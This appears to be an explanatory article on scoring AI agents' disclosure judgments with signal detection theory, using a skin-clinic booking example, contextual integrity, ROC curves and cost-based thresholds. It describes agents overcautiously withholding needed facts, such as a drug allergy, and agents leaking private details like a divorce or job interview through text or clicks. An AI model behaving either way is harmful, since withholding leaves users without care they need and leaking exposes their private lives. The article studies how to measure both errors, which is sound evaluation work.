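# Scoring AI agents' disclosure judgments as tradeoffs between oversharing and undersharing

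## Two ways to get a disclosure decision wrong

AI agents are systems, most of them built on large language models, that act for a person through tools such as email, files, forms and chat. They answer messages, fill in applications, book appointments and negotiate prices, and almost all of these tasks require sharing information about that person. A disclosure judgment is the agent's decision whether to give a particular item of information to a particular recipient. The agent overshares if it passes on something the recipient should not have, and undershares if it holds back something the recipient needed. Many tests report only one number, such as the share of cases without a leak, and an agent can get a perfect score on such a test by disclosing nothing. Weighing two opposite errors is an old problem in the psychology of perception and in diagnostic medicine, and the methods of those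 fields carry over to disclosure fairly directly.

A user asks an agent to book a first visit to a skin clinic. The agent has six facts from the user's inbox, calendar and notes: the user's date of birth, a rash that began two weeks ago, a severe allergy to penicillin, the user's salary, a divorce in progress, and a job interview with a competitor on Thursday. The clinic needs the date of birth to open a record, the rash to judge how soon to see the user, and the allergy to prescribe safely. These are needed items. The salary, the divorce and the interview are protected items, meaning that they should not reach the clinic in this context. An agent explaining the user's availability could easily mention the interview, because it is the reason the user cannot come on Thursday, but the clinic only needs to know that the user is unavailable that day.

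### Contextual integrity

A filter that blocks "sensitive" data would handle this case badly. The allergy is health information, which most such filters would stop first, and it is also the fact whose absence could injure the patient. The usual way out among researchers who study agents is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed as a benchmark for privacy: the gathering and spreading of information should fit the norms of the context in which they happen. In a later restatement, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five parameters:

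- the sender, here the user, acting through the agent;
- the subject, or the person whom the information is about, here the user again;
- the recipient, here the clinic's booking desk;
- the information type, here a drug allergy;
- the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information travels, here in confidence and for the purpose of treatment.

*Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2024) uses nearly the same case, a patient giving medical data to a doctor for a check-up, and points out that changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which may breach a norm that the old one respected. Suppose the agent adds the user's manager to the email so that the manager knows about the absence. The sender, the subject, the allergy and the request for confidence stay the same, but the new recipient changes the right answer for the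 allergy from "share" to "withhold".

The same reversal occurs in many ordinary settings. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes a shopper who has bought something online from a retailer that needs a home address. The shopper should give the address to the delivery team but not to the marketing team, even though the need for it is just as real in both cases. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point, following Nissenbaum, that when people call something secret, they usually mean it is secret from certain people.

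The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum's examples include consent, confidence, legal requirement and sale. The clinic may receive the allergy information in confidence, but not on terms that let it sell the information to a drug company. Five parameters may not be enough. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and that she is increasingly persuaded. The proposal has some force for agents, since a booking desk that takes an email address for reminders may also use it for advertising.

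Contextual integrity does not favor silence by default. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or stopping the flow of information, and so rejects talk of "trading privacy for utility." When a clinic gets the medical facts it needs, the patient has given up no privacy, because the flow was appropriate. An agent with perfect judgment would face no tradeoff between oversharing and undersharing at the clinic. It would send the three needed facts and withhold the other three. The tradeoff arises because real agents cannot always tell which facts are which, so a general push towards caution makes them withhold some needed facts, and a general push towards helpfulness makes them share some protected ones.

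Professional rules for human staff already treat both oversharing and undersharing as errors. *The Eight Caldicott Principles* (2020), which govern confidential information in British health and social care, limit staff to the minimum necessary information and to strict need-to-know access. Under the same principles, the duty to share information for a patient's care "is as important as the duty to protect patient confidentiality". Guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, likewise requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose and limited to what is necessary for it. In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment agency asks every applicant the same health questions, though the answers are relevant only for certain manual jobs and excessive for an office job.

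Some information is appropriate to share but not needed, and anyone who builds a test has to decide how to score it. Suppose the agent also knows that the user travels by bus. The clinic doesn't need this fact, but no obvious norm forbids mentioning it. The Caldicott rule of minimum necessary information would exclude it, and a test based on that rule would treat every unneeded item as protected. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses a looser rule, with one list of items that a message must include and another of items that it must exclude. The choice affects the score because the stricter rule counts harmless details as oversharing.

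Agents can also give a vague version of a private fact instead of stating or withholding it. "The user has a commitment on Thursday" is true and useful but vague. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this generalizing. In the paper's scoring, a second model reads the exchange and guesses the private fact, and a guess that gets only the category right counts as half a leak. The paper also had a simulated recipient ask two natural follow-up questions. Across seven models, the share of private facts that the second model recovered exactly from generalized replies rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points after the follow-up. A test that scores only the first message may therefore count a vague answer as withholding when the agent would have revealed the fact by its third message.

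### The four outcomes

With the items sorted into needed and protected, every disclosure judgment has one of four outcomes.

| | Agent shares | Agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed item** (the allergy) | Hit: the clinic can prescribe safely | Miss, or undersharing: the clinic may prescribe penicillin |
| **Protected item** (the interview) | False alarm, or oversharing: the clinic learns of the user's job search | Correct rejection: the job search stays private |

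Two rates describe the whole table. The conveyance rate, H, is the share of needed items that the agent passes on, and the leak rate, F, is the share of protected items that it passes on. The undersharing rate is then 1 − H, and the correct withholding rate is 1 − F. If the agent sends the clinic the date of birth, the rash and the interview, its conveyance rate is two thirds and its leak rate is one third.

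In this scheme, "share" is the positive response. As with a medical test, "positive" identifies the answer given and doesn't mean the answer was good. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, insists that anyone quoting such rates must specify what "positive" refers to. This is worth doing here because papers on language models use different conventions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models act, matches the convention above by treating action as the positive response. A warranted action is a hit and an unwarranted one is a false alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treat refusal as the positive response, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Because their false alarms are failures to help, a reader who copied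 their false-alarm rate into a column of leak rates would record overcaution as leakage.

From here on, "sensitivity" has its meaning from signal detection theory, which is how well the agent separates needed items from protected ones, regardless of how readily it shares in general. Metz, like most medical writers, uses the word for the hit rate alone, and neither meaning refers to sensitive data.

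### Why one rate misleads

An agent that withholds all six facts from the clinic scores 100% on a test that counts only leaks, even though the user gets no appointment. An agent that sends all six scores 100% on a test that counts only whether the clinic got what it needed. Ebead and colleagues describe this problem for their own scenarios, which fall into four types. Withholding is right in three of them and sharing is right in the fourth. An agent that always withholds therefore gets every case right in the first three types and every case wrong in the fourth, and an agent that always shares gets the opposite results. Goel and Gurevych count refusals separately for the same reason.

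Another weakness of leak-only pass rates is that, in the many tests where one leaked item fails the whole case, they depend on how many protected items each case contains. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of leaking each protected item, independently of the others. With three protected items per case, as at the clinic, it passes 73% of cases. With ten, the same agent passes 35%.

The natural repair is to count both kinds of correct decision and report accuracy, the share of all items that the agent handled rightly. Metz explains why this does not work, with an example from diagnosis. If 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who ignores the evidence and always declares it absent is right 95% of the time. The reason lies in how accuracy combines the two rates. Where p is the base rate, the proportion of items that are appropriate to share,

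Accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

The agent contributes H and F. Whoever assembles the test contributes p.

Metz then compares two hypothetical tests, each applied to the same 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The same figures can describe two agents that each handle 1,200 items, 200 needed and 1,000 protected. Agent A shares 140 of the needed items and leaks 100 of the protected ones. Agent B shares only 80 needed items and leaks 40 protected ones. Each makes 160 mistakes, for an accuracy of 87%, but A's mistakes are mostly leaks and B's are mostly omissions. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the two agents, even though a user mainly worried about exposure would want B and one mainly worried that the clinic never hears about the allergy would want A.

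In the table below, both agents stay the same and only the mix of items changes. The middle column has Metz's mix, and the columns on either side follow from the formula.

| Agent | Conveyance rate | Leak rate | Accuracy, 5% of items needed | Accuracy, 17% needed | Accuracy, 60% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 89% | 87% | 78% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 93% | 87% | 62% |
| Always withholds | 0% | 0% | 95% | 83% | 40% |
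| Always shares | 100% | 100% | 5% | 17% | 60% |

B beats A when needed items are rare, ties with it in the middle and loses badly when they are common. With 5% of items needed, the agent that never discloses anything beats both. None of these agents changed its behavior between columns, so accuracy rankings partly reflect how well each agent's habits suit the test's mix of needed and unneeded items.

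A test with equal numbers of needed and protected items gives 50% to both an agent that always withholds and one that always shares, but it can still give the same score to agents with opposite faults. Agent A, which conveys 70% of needed items and leaks 10% of protected ones, scores 80% on such a test. So does an agent that conveys 90% of needed items and leaks 30% of protected ones, even though it leaks three times as often. Metz concludes that no correction or normalization for the base rate can make accuracy an adequate index, and that the two kinds of error need separate scores.

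Reporting two separate rates is a large improvement, but the rates do not show whether one agent is better than another or just more willing to disclose. Metz observes that the figures for the two diagnostic tests could change simply because someone chose a different threshold for calling a case positive. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms. Agent B conveys less than agent A and also leaks less. We would expect this pattern if B were the same agent as A but told to be careful, or roughly this pattern if B were a weaker agent that happened to be more reticent.

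A disclosure score must therefore show whether the agent can tell needed items from protected ones, how ready it is to share when the evidence is mixed, and whether that readiness is right for this use.

In Ebead and colleagues' simulated conversations, models playing the holder of private information gave it to rightful recipients, but also to people with no right to it when a real process required the information. For example, a fellow student could get the bank details that a billing office needed for a refund. This looks like a failure to tell the two recipients apart. When the researchers gave the holder a trusting background, it disclosed bank details in conversations where they weren't needed. With a skeptical background, it was more reluctant to share, sometimes even with a person entitled to the answer. This looks more like a change in readiness to share, which reduces either oversharing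 or undersharing but increases the other.

How ready an agent should be to share depends on how much harm each error does and how often each kind of item comes up. At the clinic, a missed allergy could put the user in hospital, while a receptionist who learns about the job interview will probably do nothing with it, so an agent in doubt should lean towards sharing. The same lean would be a mistake in an email to the user's manager, because mentioning the interview could lose the user their job and the allergy is none of the manager's business.

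## Signal detection theory: separating sensitivity from criterion

Metz's agent B conveyed less than agent A and also leaked less, so B could be a weaker agent or only a more cautious one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by converting the two rates, H and F, into d′ (read "d-prime"), the agent's sensitivity, and c, its criterion, or how much evidence it requires before it shares.

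Swets borrowed signal detection theory from the radar experts of the Second World War, who had to find a few meaningful echoes in a great deal of noise, according to *John Swets*, an award profile from the Association for Psychological Science. Much of the work took place at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors and Wilson Tanner applied the ideas to perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer who receives a varying voltage should decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets (1954) used much the same terms in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* to analyze how people look for a faint light on a uniform background. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954),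 reported that human observers tend towards the behavior that maximizes their expected gain. Most later users learned the method from Green and Swets's book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea that errors come from noise to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 considered people comparing two nearly equal weights. Someone holding 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will sometimes judge the lighter weight to be heavier. On Fechner's account, the lighter weight did feel heavier on that trial, so the person was not guessing. Likewise, an agent that tells the clinic about the job interview may have mistaken the interview for useful information.

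### The model

Suppose each item gives the agent some amount of evidence that sharing is appropriate, measured on a single scale. At the clinic, the allergy is high on the scale, the salary is low, and the interview is in between. Over many cases, the needed items form one distribution and the protected items form another with a lower average. The two overlap because some protected items look useful and some needed ones look private. The agent shares every item above a cut-off. H is the fraction of needed items above the cut-off, and F is the fraction of protected items above it.

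In the simplest version, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of the scale. The function z converts a rate to a position on that scale by finding the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets include this function (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

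Agent A leaks 10% of protected items, so its cut-off lies 1.282 standard deviations above the protected mean. It shares 70% of needed items, so the same cut-off lies 0.524 standard deviations below the needed mean. The two means must therefore be 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.806 standard deviations apart. In general, put the protected mean at 0, the needed mean at d′ and the cut-off at k. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting the first from the second removes the cut-off:

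d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross and the evidence favors neither answer. The midpoint is at d′/2, so c = k − d′/2, and substituting for k and d′ gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the agent cannot tell needed items from protected ones. A positive c means it tends to withhold, and a negative c means it tends to disclose.

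Agent A scored 80% on a test with equal numbers of needed and protected items. So did an agent that conveys 90% and leaks 30%, here called E. The formulas separate them:

| Agent | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| E | 90% | 30% | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 40% | 4% | −0.253 | −1.751 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A and E distinguish equally well between what the recipient should and shouldn't get, and their cut-offs lie equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. B has a higher cut-off than A and also distinguishes less well. If A raised its cut-off until it leaked only 4% of protected items, it would still convey 52% of the needed ones, compared with B's 40%.

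Accuracies can also differ while sensitivity stays the same. Wixted describes two participants in a test of memory for faces. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. The other calls 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones old. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, so a researcher who relied on accuracy would conclude that the second participant has the worse memory, although d′ is 2.0 for both.

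Low sensitivity and a misplaced criterion need different fixes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is that they become less willing to call an item faulty, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports a similar contrast between two language models. They had almost equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples.

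### The ROC curve

If sensitivity stays fixed while the cut-off slides along the scale, H and F rise and fall together. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots every pair of rates that results, with F along the bottom and H up the side. For an agent with A's sensitivity, the curve passes through these operating points:

| Criterion c | Leak rate F | Conveyance rate H | Accuracy, half of items needed |
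|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 0.85 | 4% | 52% | 74% |
| 0.38 | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 0 | 18% | 82% | 82% |
| −0.38 | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| −0.90 | 50% | 96% | 73% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the agent shares nothing, climbs steeply, and then flattens towards the top right corner, where it shares everything. Near the start, raising the leak rate from 1% to 4% of protected items lets the agent share 22 more of every hundred needed items. Near the end, leaking 20 more of every hundred protected items lets it share six more. The best point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the base rates of protected and needed items.

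An agent with d′ = 0 moves along the diagonal, where H equals F. As d′ increases, the curve bows further towards the top left corner, so the area under it also measures sensitivity. This area ranges from 0.5 for an agent that cannot discriminate to 1 for a perfect one. Under the equal-variance model it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion. The area is 0.90 for A and E, and 0.86 for B.

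The area under the ROC curve also has a meaning that does not depend on normal distributions. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that it should equal the proportion of correct choices when an agent is given one needed item and one protected item and asked which is more appropriate to share. This forced-choice task measures discrimination without a cut-off, because the agent only compares two items. It does not measure how readily the agent shares when it is not asked to compare items.

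### Rates of zero and one

If an agent leaks nothing in a test, F is 0, z(0) is minus infinity, and the formulas break down. They also break down if the agent conveys every needed item. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the rates. Its advocates apply it to every data set, even those without rates of 0 or 1.

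An agent that conveys 45 of 50 needed items and leaks none of 20 protected ones has corrected rates of 45.5/51 = 0.892 and 0.5/21 = 0.024, which give d′ = 3.22 and c = 0.37. If it had instead leaked none of 200 protected items, the corrected leak rate would be 0.5/201 and d′ would be 4.05. The correction reflects that zero leaks in 20 chances is weaker evidence of skill than zero in 200, but it also makes d′ depend heavily on the size of the test.

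Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare the log-linear correction with a common alternative that replaces only the extreme rates, changing 0 to 1/(2N) and 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. The log-linear correction usually gave less biased estimates, and its average estimate was always below the true d′. The alternative could overestimate or underestimate d′. Both did worse as the criterion moved away from neutral, so a very reticent agent is likely to look less discriminating than it is. Wixted advises treating frequent rates of 0 or 1 as a fault in the procedure, such as a task that is too easy or has too few trials, and fixing that first.

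For an agent that never shares anything, the hit and false-alarm rates are both 0, and most researchers set d′ to 0. In this case, that is safer than using the log-linear correction, which would give the agent a nonzero d′ only because the numbers of needed and protected items differ. With Metz's 200 needed and 1,000 protected items, the corrected rates would be 0.5/201 and 0.5/1,001, giving a d′ of 0.48.

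### When the two distributions differ in spread

So far we have assumed that both distributions have the same standard deviation. Needed items might well vary more than the others, since they range from a date of birth that every form requests to a sensitive medical fact that only one recipient should have. If so, d′ changes as the cut-off moves.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) at several cut-offs shows whether the variances are equal. Normal distributions give a straight line, the z-ROC, whose slope s equals the standard deviation of the protected items divided by that of the needed items. A slope of 1 means equal variance. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected curves from perception, memory, medical imaging, weather forecasting and other fields. Straight lines fitted them well, but the slopes generally ran from 0.5 to 1.5. Four observers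 detecting flashes of light, for example, had slopes of 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small language models on factual questions and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. Those slopes may not carry over to disclosure, which is a different task from factual recall, but they are a reason not to assume equal variance.

Suppose, for example, that agent A's true slope is 0.7. At its present cut-off, it leaks 10%, conveys 70% and has a calculated d′ of 1.81. If it became stricter and leaked only 1%, it would convey 42%, and its calculated d′ would rise to 2.12. If it relaxed and leaked 30%, it would convey 85%, and its calculated d′ would fall to 1.58. An instruction to be careful would therefore appear to improve the agent's judgment even if it only moved the cut-off.

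An index that allows for the slope avoids this. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives it as the intercept of the z-ROC line multiplied by a scaling factor:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

When s = 1, d_a equals d′. For the agent with a slope of 0.7 it comes to 1.65 at all three cut-offs.

A single operating point cannot determine the slope of the z-ROC, because a line of any slope can pass through one point. H and F are just enough to determine the two unknowns in the equal-variance model, d′ and c, but the unequal-variance model adds a third. If the slope were 1.66, agents A and B would lie on the same curve, and B would be A with a higher cut-off. That slope is just outside the range where Swets found almost all slopes, so B is probably the weaker agent, but this conclusion depends on other people's data about other tasks.

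Swets gives two ways to get more points. The experimenter can have the observer adopt a different criterion in each group of trials, which for an agent means running the same cases under instructions of varying strictness. Or the observer can rate how appropriate it would be to share each item, say from 1 to 6, and the experimenter can treat each boundary between ratings as a cut-off. Six ratings yield five points from one run, so this method needs fewer runs, but an agent's ratings may not match what it does when it writes the email.

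Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, can alter sensitivity as well as the criterion. Cacioli expected it to shift only the criterion, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15, in part because the model was rating its confidence in different answers at different temperatures. Unequal variance can't normally be estimated from a single point on the curve, but Lages's *A Hierarchical Signal Detection Model with Unequal Variance for Binary Responses* presents a statistical model that estimates it from the yes-or-no answers of many observers. This method assumes that the observers are a random sample, which a handful of related language models is not.

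### What the measures depend on

The proportion of needed items in a test distorts accuracy but does not affect d′ or c, as long as any added items resemble the old ones and the agent does not adjust its cut-off to that proportion.

Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, states that sensitivity should not change with rewards or base rates but does depend on the observer's ability and the difficulty of the task. A test that asks agents to withhold salaries from a skin clinic will therefore give higher values of d′ than a harder one that asks them to withhold a medical detail about a different treatment from the same clinic.

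The criterion also shifts with difficulty. An agent might take two tests with the same fixed cut-off, at 1.5 on the evidence scale. Both tests contain the same needed items, which average 2.5. The protected items in the first test are obvious and average 0, while those in the second are deceptive and average 1.5.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with obvious protected items | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
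| Test with deceptive protected items | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.50 |

The agent looks mildly reticent in one test and clearly forthcoming in the other, though its cut-off is the same in both, because c is measured from a midpoint that differs between the tests. For this reason, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* holds that a criterion estimated from ordinary yes-or-no labels cannot be compared across benchmarks. The paper avoids this problem in its own test by asking about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a damp room, where a rule computes how much each action helps and zero is the same boundary for every model. Disclosure has no such rule, so d′ and c can rank agents on the same items, or compare one agent under two instructions, but a d′ of 2 for one agent on one benchmark and 1.5 for another agent on a different benchmark do not show that the first agent has better judgment.

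### Whether one scale is enough

Signal detection theory can combine the five parameters of contextual integrity into one quantity, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of all the evidence if the item were needed, divided by its probability if the item were protected. The ratio can take in any number of features, and no decision rule does better than a cut-off on it. The theory had to reduce many values to one decision from the start, because the voltage that Peterson and colleagues considered takes a new value at every instant, yet the observer has to give one answer.

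This reply shows that one scale is enough for an ideal agent, but a language model may combine the features badly. For instance, it may give great weight to the type of information and little to the recipient. It would then discriminate well when the type determines whether to disclose and poorly when only the recipient has changed, and a single d′ for the whole test would average the two. Calculating d′ separately for each kind of contrast avoids this.

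Agents can also disclose information through clicks as well as text. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, describes one agent that types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into a shop's search bar. Another types only "glucose test strips" but still reveals the divorce by clicking on a filter for divorce party supplies. An agent could have a strict cut-off for what it writes and a very loose one for what it clicks, and a test that covers only the text would count the second agent as discreet.

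The evidence may also not be a matter of degree. An agent might either recognize a norm or not, and guess when it does not. This account, which assumes a fixed high threshold, predicts a straight ROC line. A National Academies chapter on human detection reports that measured curves are bowed, which is one reason to reject the threshold account for people. Language models may be less graded. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, the rate at which models approved an action jumped once, near the point where the action stopped doing harm, and was flat on either side, so models approved strongly helpful actions no more often than slightly helpful ones. The models may still have graded internal evidence that does not track the researchers' scale, but the result is a reason to measure the exact shape of a model's ROC curve rather than assume it.

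### Different cut-offs for different recipients

An agent may rightly be more open with a doctor than with an employer. Suppose its d′ is 2.0 with both, but its c is −1 with the doctor and +1 with the employer. It then conveys 98% of needed items to the doctor and leaks 50% of protected ones, while with the employer it conveys 50% and leaks 2%. A test that pools equal numbers of cases from the two finds H = 74% and F = 26%, which gives d′ = 1.28 and c = 0. The pooled figures understate the agent's sensitivity and hide its leaning toward openness with the doctor and caution with the employer. More test cases would not help, because the error comes from pooling cases with different criteria, not from sampling.

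Pooling can also raise d′. If 90% of the doctor's items are needed and 90% of the employer's are protected, with the same 100 items for each, the pooled rates become 93% and 7% and d′ rises to 2.94. The agent gets credit for knowing that doctors usually need information and employers usually don't. That knowledge is real, but it is little help in deciding which facts a given doctor should have. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from subjects with comparable sensitivity and bias, and the same applies to recipients. Calculating d′ for each recipient and then averaging gives 2.0 in both examples.

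The agent's criterion may also vary from one run to the next with the same recipient. Rosner and Kochanski (2009) note that signal detection theory assumes a criterion with no variance, and that critics have often challenged this assumption. The variance of the criterion adds to that of the evidence, and Kornbrot points out that a simple test of sharing or withholding cannot separate the two. If the criterion varied as much as the evidence does, a true d′ of 2.0 would be measured as 1.41. The source of the variance hardly matters to a user, since a leak caused by inconsistency is still a leak. But a developer would want to know it, because making the agent more consistent is a different job from teaching it the norms.

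### Measures without assumed distributions

To avoid these assumptions, psychologists have often used A′, which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single operating point. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, sampled 40 of the 403 articles that cited A′ or related measures. Of the 28 that used them to analyze data, 89% justified the choice on the grounds that the measures made no distributional assumptions.

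Macmillan and Creelman showed that A′ also depends on assumptions about the underlying distributions. Any formula that computes sensitivity from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates also determines which other pairs would get the same score, and those pairs form an ROC curve. The curves implied by A′ match logistic distributions (bell-shaped, much like the normal) when sensitivity is low, and flat, rectangular distributions when it is high. Measured ROC curves do not support the rectangular kind. Wixted's two participants have the same d′, but their A′ scores are 0.90 and 0.86. The difference H − F implies rectangular distributions at every level of sensitivity, as does accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each type of item. Wixted concludes that every sensitivity measure based on one pair of rates implies a theory, including the measures that researchers choose in order to avoid theory.

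The area under a full ROC curve avoids assumptions about distributions but requires several operating points. In Kornbrot's comparison of rival measures, which used detailed data from four people judging visual stimuli, area measures were the most consistent. They are a sensible choice for agents whenever a test can collect ratings or vary the instructions. The area still depends on how hard the chosen items are, and pooling recipients with different cut-offs distorts it as it distorts d′. It also gives weight to operating points that no one would use because the agent would leak most of what it should protect.

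## How costs and base rates set the right threshold

An agent with a d′ of 2 can convey 58% of needed items while leaking 3.6% of protected ones, or it can convey 90% while leaking 24%. Both points lie on the same ROC curve, so sensitivity is equal at both and can't be used to choose between them. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the agent encounters each kind of item.

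### The rule for a single item

Suppose the agent finds a note about an old knee operation and has to decide whether to mention it to the skin clinic. Let q be the probability, given everything the agent knows, that the clinic needs this fact. If the agent shares it, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of one overshared item. If the agent withholds it, the expected cost is q × C_under, where C_under is the cost of one undershared item. Sharing is cheaper when the first figure is below the second, which rearranges to

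q > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If oversharing does five times as much harm as undersharing, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An agent that is 70% sure the clinic needs the fact should therefore withhold it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The two costs affect the threshold only through their ratio. Costs of 5 and 1 give the same threshold as costs of 500 and 100. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one leak, but doesn't have to put a monetary value on a leak. Studies of human judgment are one source for that ratio.

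Strictly, each cost is a difference between two outcomes, because correct decisions can have good or bad consequences too. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) builds its formula for the best criterion from two such differences. For disclosure, C_over is how much worse it is to share a protected item than to withhold it, and C_under is how much worse it is to withhold a needed item than to share it. A user who hates having the rash described even to a doctor has a lower C_under for the rash than a user who doesn't mind. A test that counts only leaks treats withholding a needed item as no worse than sharing it. This makes C_under 0 and the threshold 1, so the agent should never share anything.

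The harm from each kind of mistake also varies from item to item, so *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each record its own threshold. If leaving out the penicillin allergy is 99 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the agent should share it when there is even a 1% chance that the clinic needs it. The agent should be 99% sure before telling the user's manager about the job interview if telling the manager wrongly is 99 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out.

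The rule needs both costs, but instructions to agents often supply only one. "Be careful with personal data" hints at the cost of a leak but not the cost of an omission. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small language models notice when a cost is missing. Each test case described a decision, such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out, and half the cases replaced at least one of the two error costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. When both costs were present, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, and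 Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models as fairly coherent by comparison.

An agent with no stated costs still behaves as if it had some. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares two rules for when a model should answer a question, one with an explicit cost for wrong answers and one with no cost setting. The second rule made almost exactly the same choices as the first did when the cost of a wrong answer equaled the value of a right one.

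### The same rule on the evidence scale

The threshold on q does not mention the base rate, because q already includes it. To see its effect, we can separate what the agent knew before looking at the item from what the item itself reveals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is needed equal the odds before looking, P(needed)/P(protected), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The agent should share when these odds exceed the cost ratio, C_over/C_under. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed

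β* = [P(protected) / P(needed)] × (C_over / C_under)

In the equal-variance model, a point x on the evidence scale, measured from the midpoint between the two means, has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c* = ln β* / d′

The base rate and the relative harm of each error can favor opposite choices. Maniscalco and colleagues give an example that translates directly to disclosure. If needed items are twice as common as protected ones, the base rate favors sharing. But if a leak is also three times as bad as an omission, β* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, and the agent should lean slightly towards withholding.

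The next table applies the formula to an agent with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 5.

| Share of items needed | β* | c* | Conveyance rate H | Leak rate F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 45 | 1.90 | 18% | 0.2% |
| Half | 5 | 0.80 | 58% | 3.6% |
| Nine in ten | 0.56 | −0.29 | 90% | 24% |

The agent has the same skill in every row, and each row shows its lowest-cost behavior for that mix of items. An evaluator who saw only the top row might still call it uselessly secretive, and one who saw only the bottom row might call it reckless. Changing the costs can have an effect of similar size. In the *Credal* experiments, a Llama model answered 54% of a set of questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was half the reward for a right one, and 16% when the penalty was four times the reward.

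Because the formula divides by d′, a weaker agent should set a more extreme criterion. With half the items needed and a cost ratio of 5, an agent with a d′ of 1 should set its criterion at 1.61 and convey only 13% of needed items. An agent with a d′ of 3 should set it at 0.54 and convey 83%. Their leak rates are almost the same, at 1.7% and 2.1%. When leaks are the worse error, better judgment mostly gets more useful information to the recipient, so a test that measured only leaks would miss nearly all of the improvement.

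If the two distributions differ in spread, the rule for β* still holds but the formula for c* does not. A single cut-off on the evidence scale may no longer be the best policy, because the likelihood ratio can rise again at the far end.

### What a change in the base rate does

The base rate affects where the cut-off should be, how accurate the agent looks, and what share of its disclosures are wrong. The table above covers the cut-off. To isolate the other two effects, suppose the agent uses a cut-off of 0.80, which suits an even mix, at every base rate.

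| Share of items needed | Accuracy | Share of disclosures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 93% | 36% |
| Half | 77% | 6% |
| Nine in ten | 62% | 0.7% |

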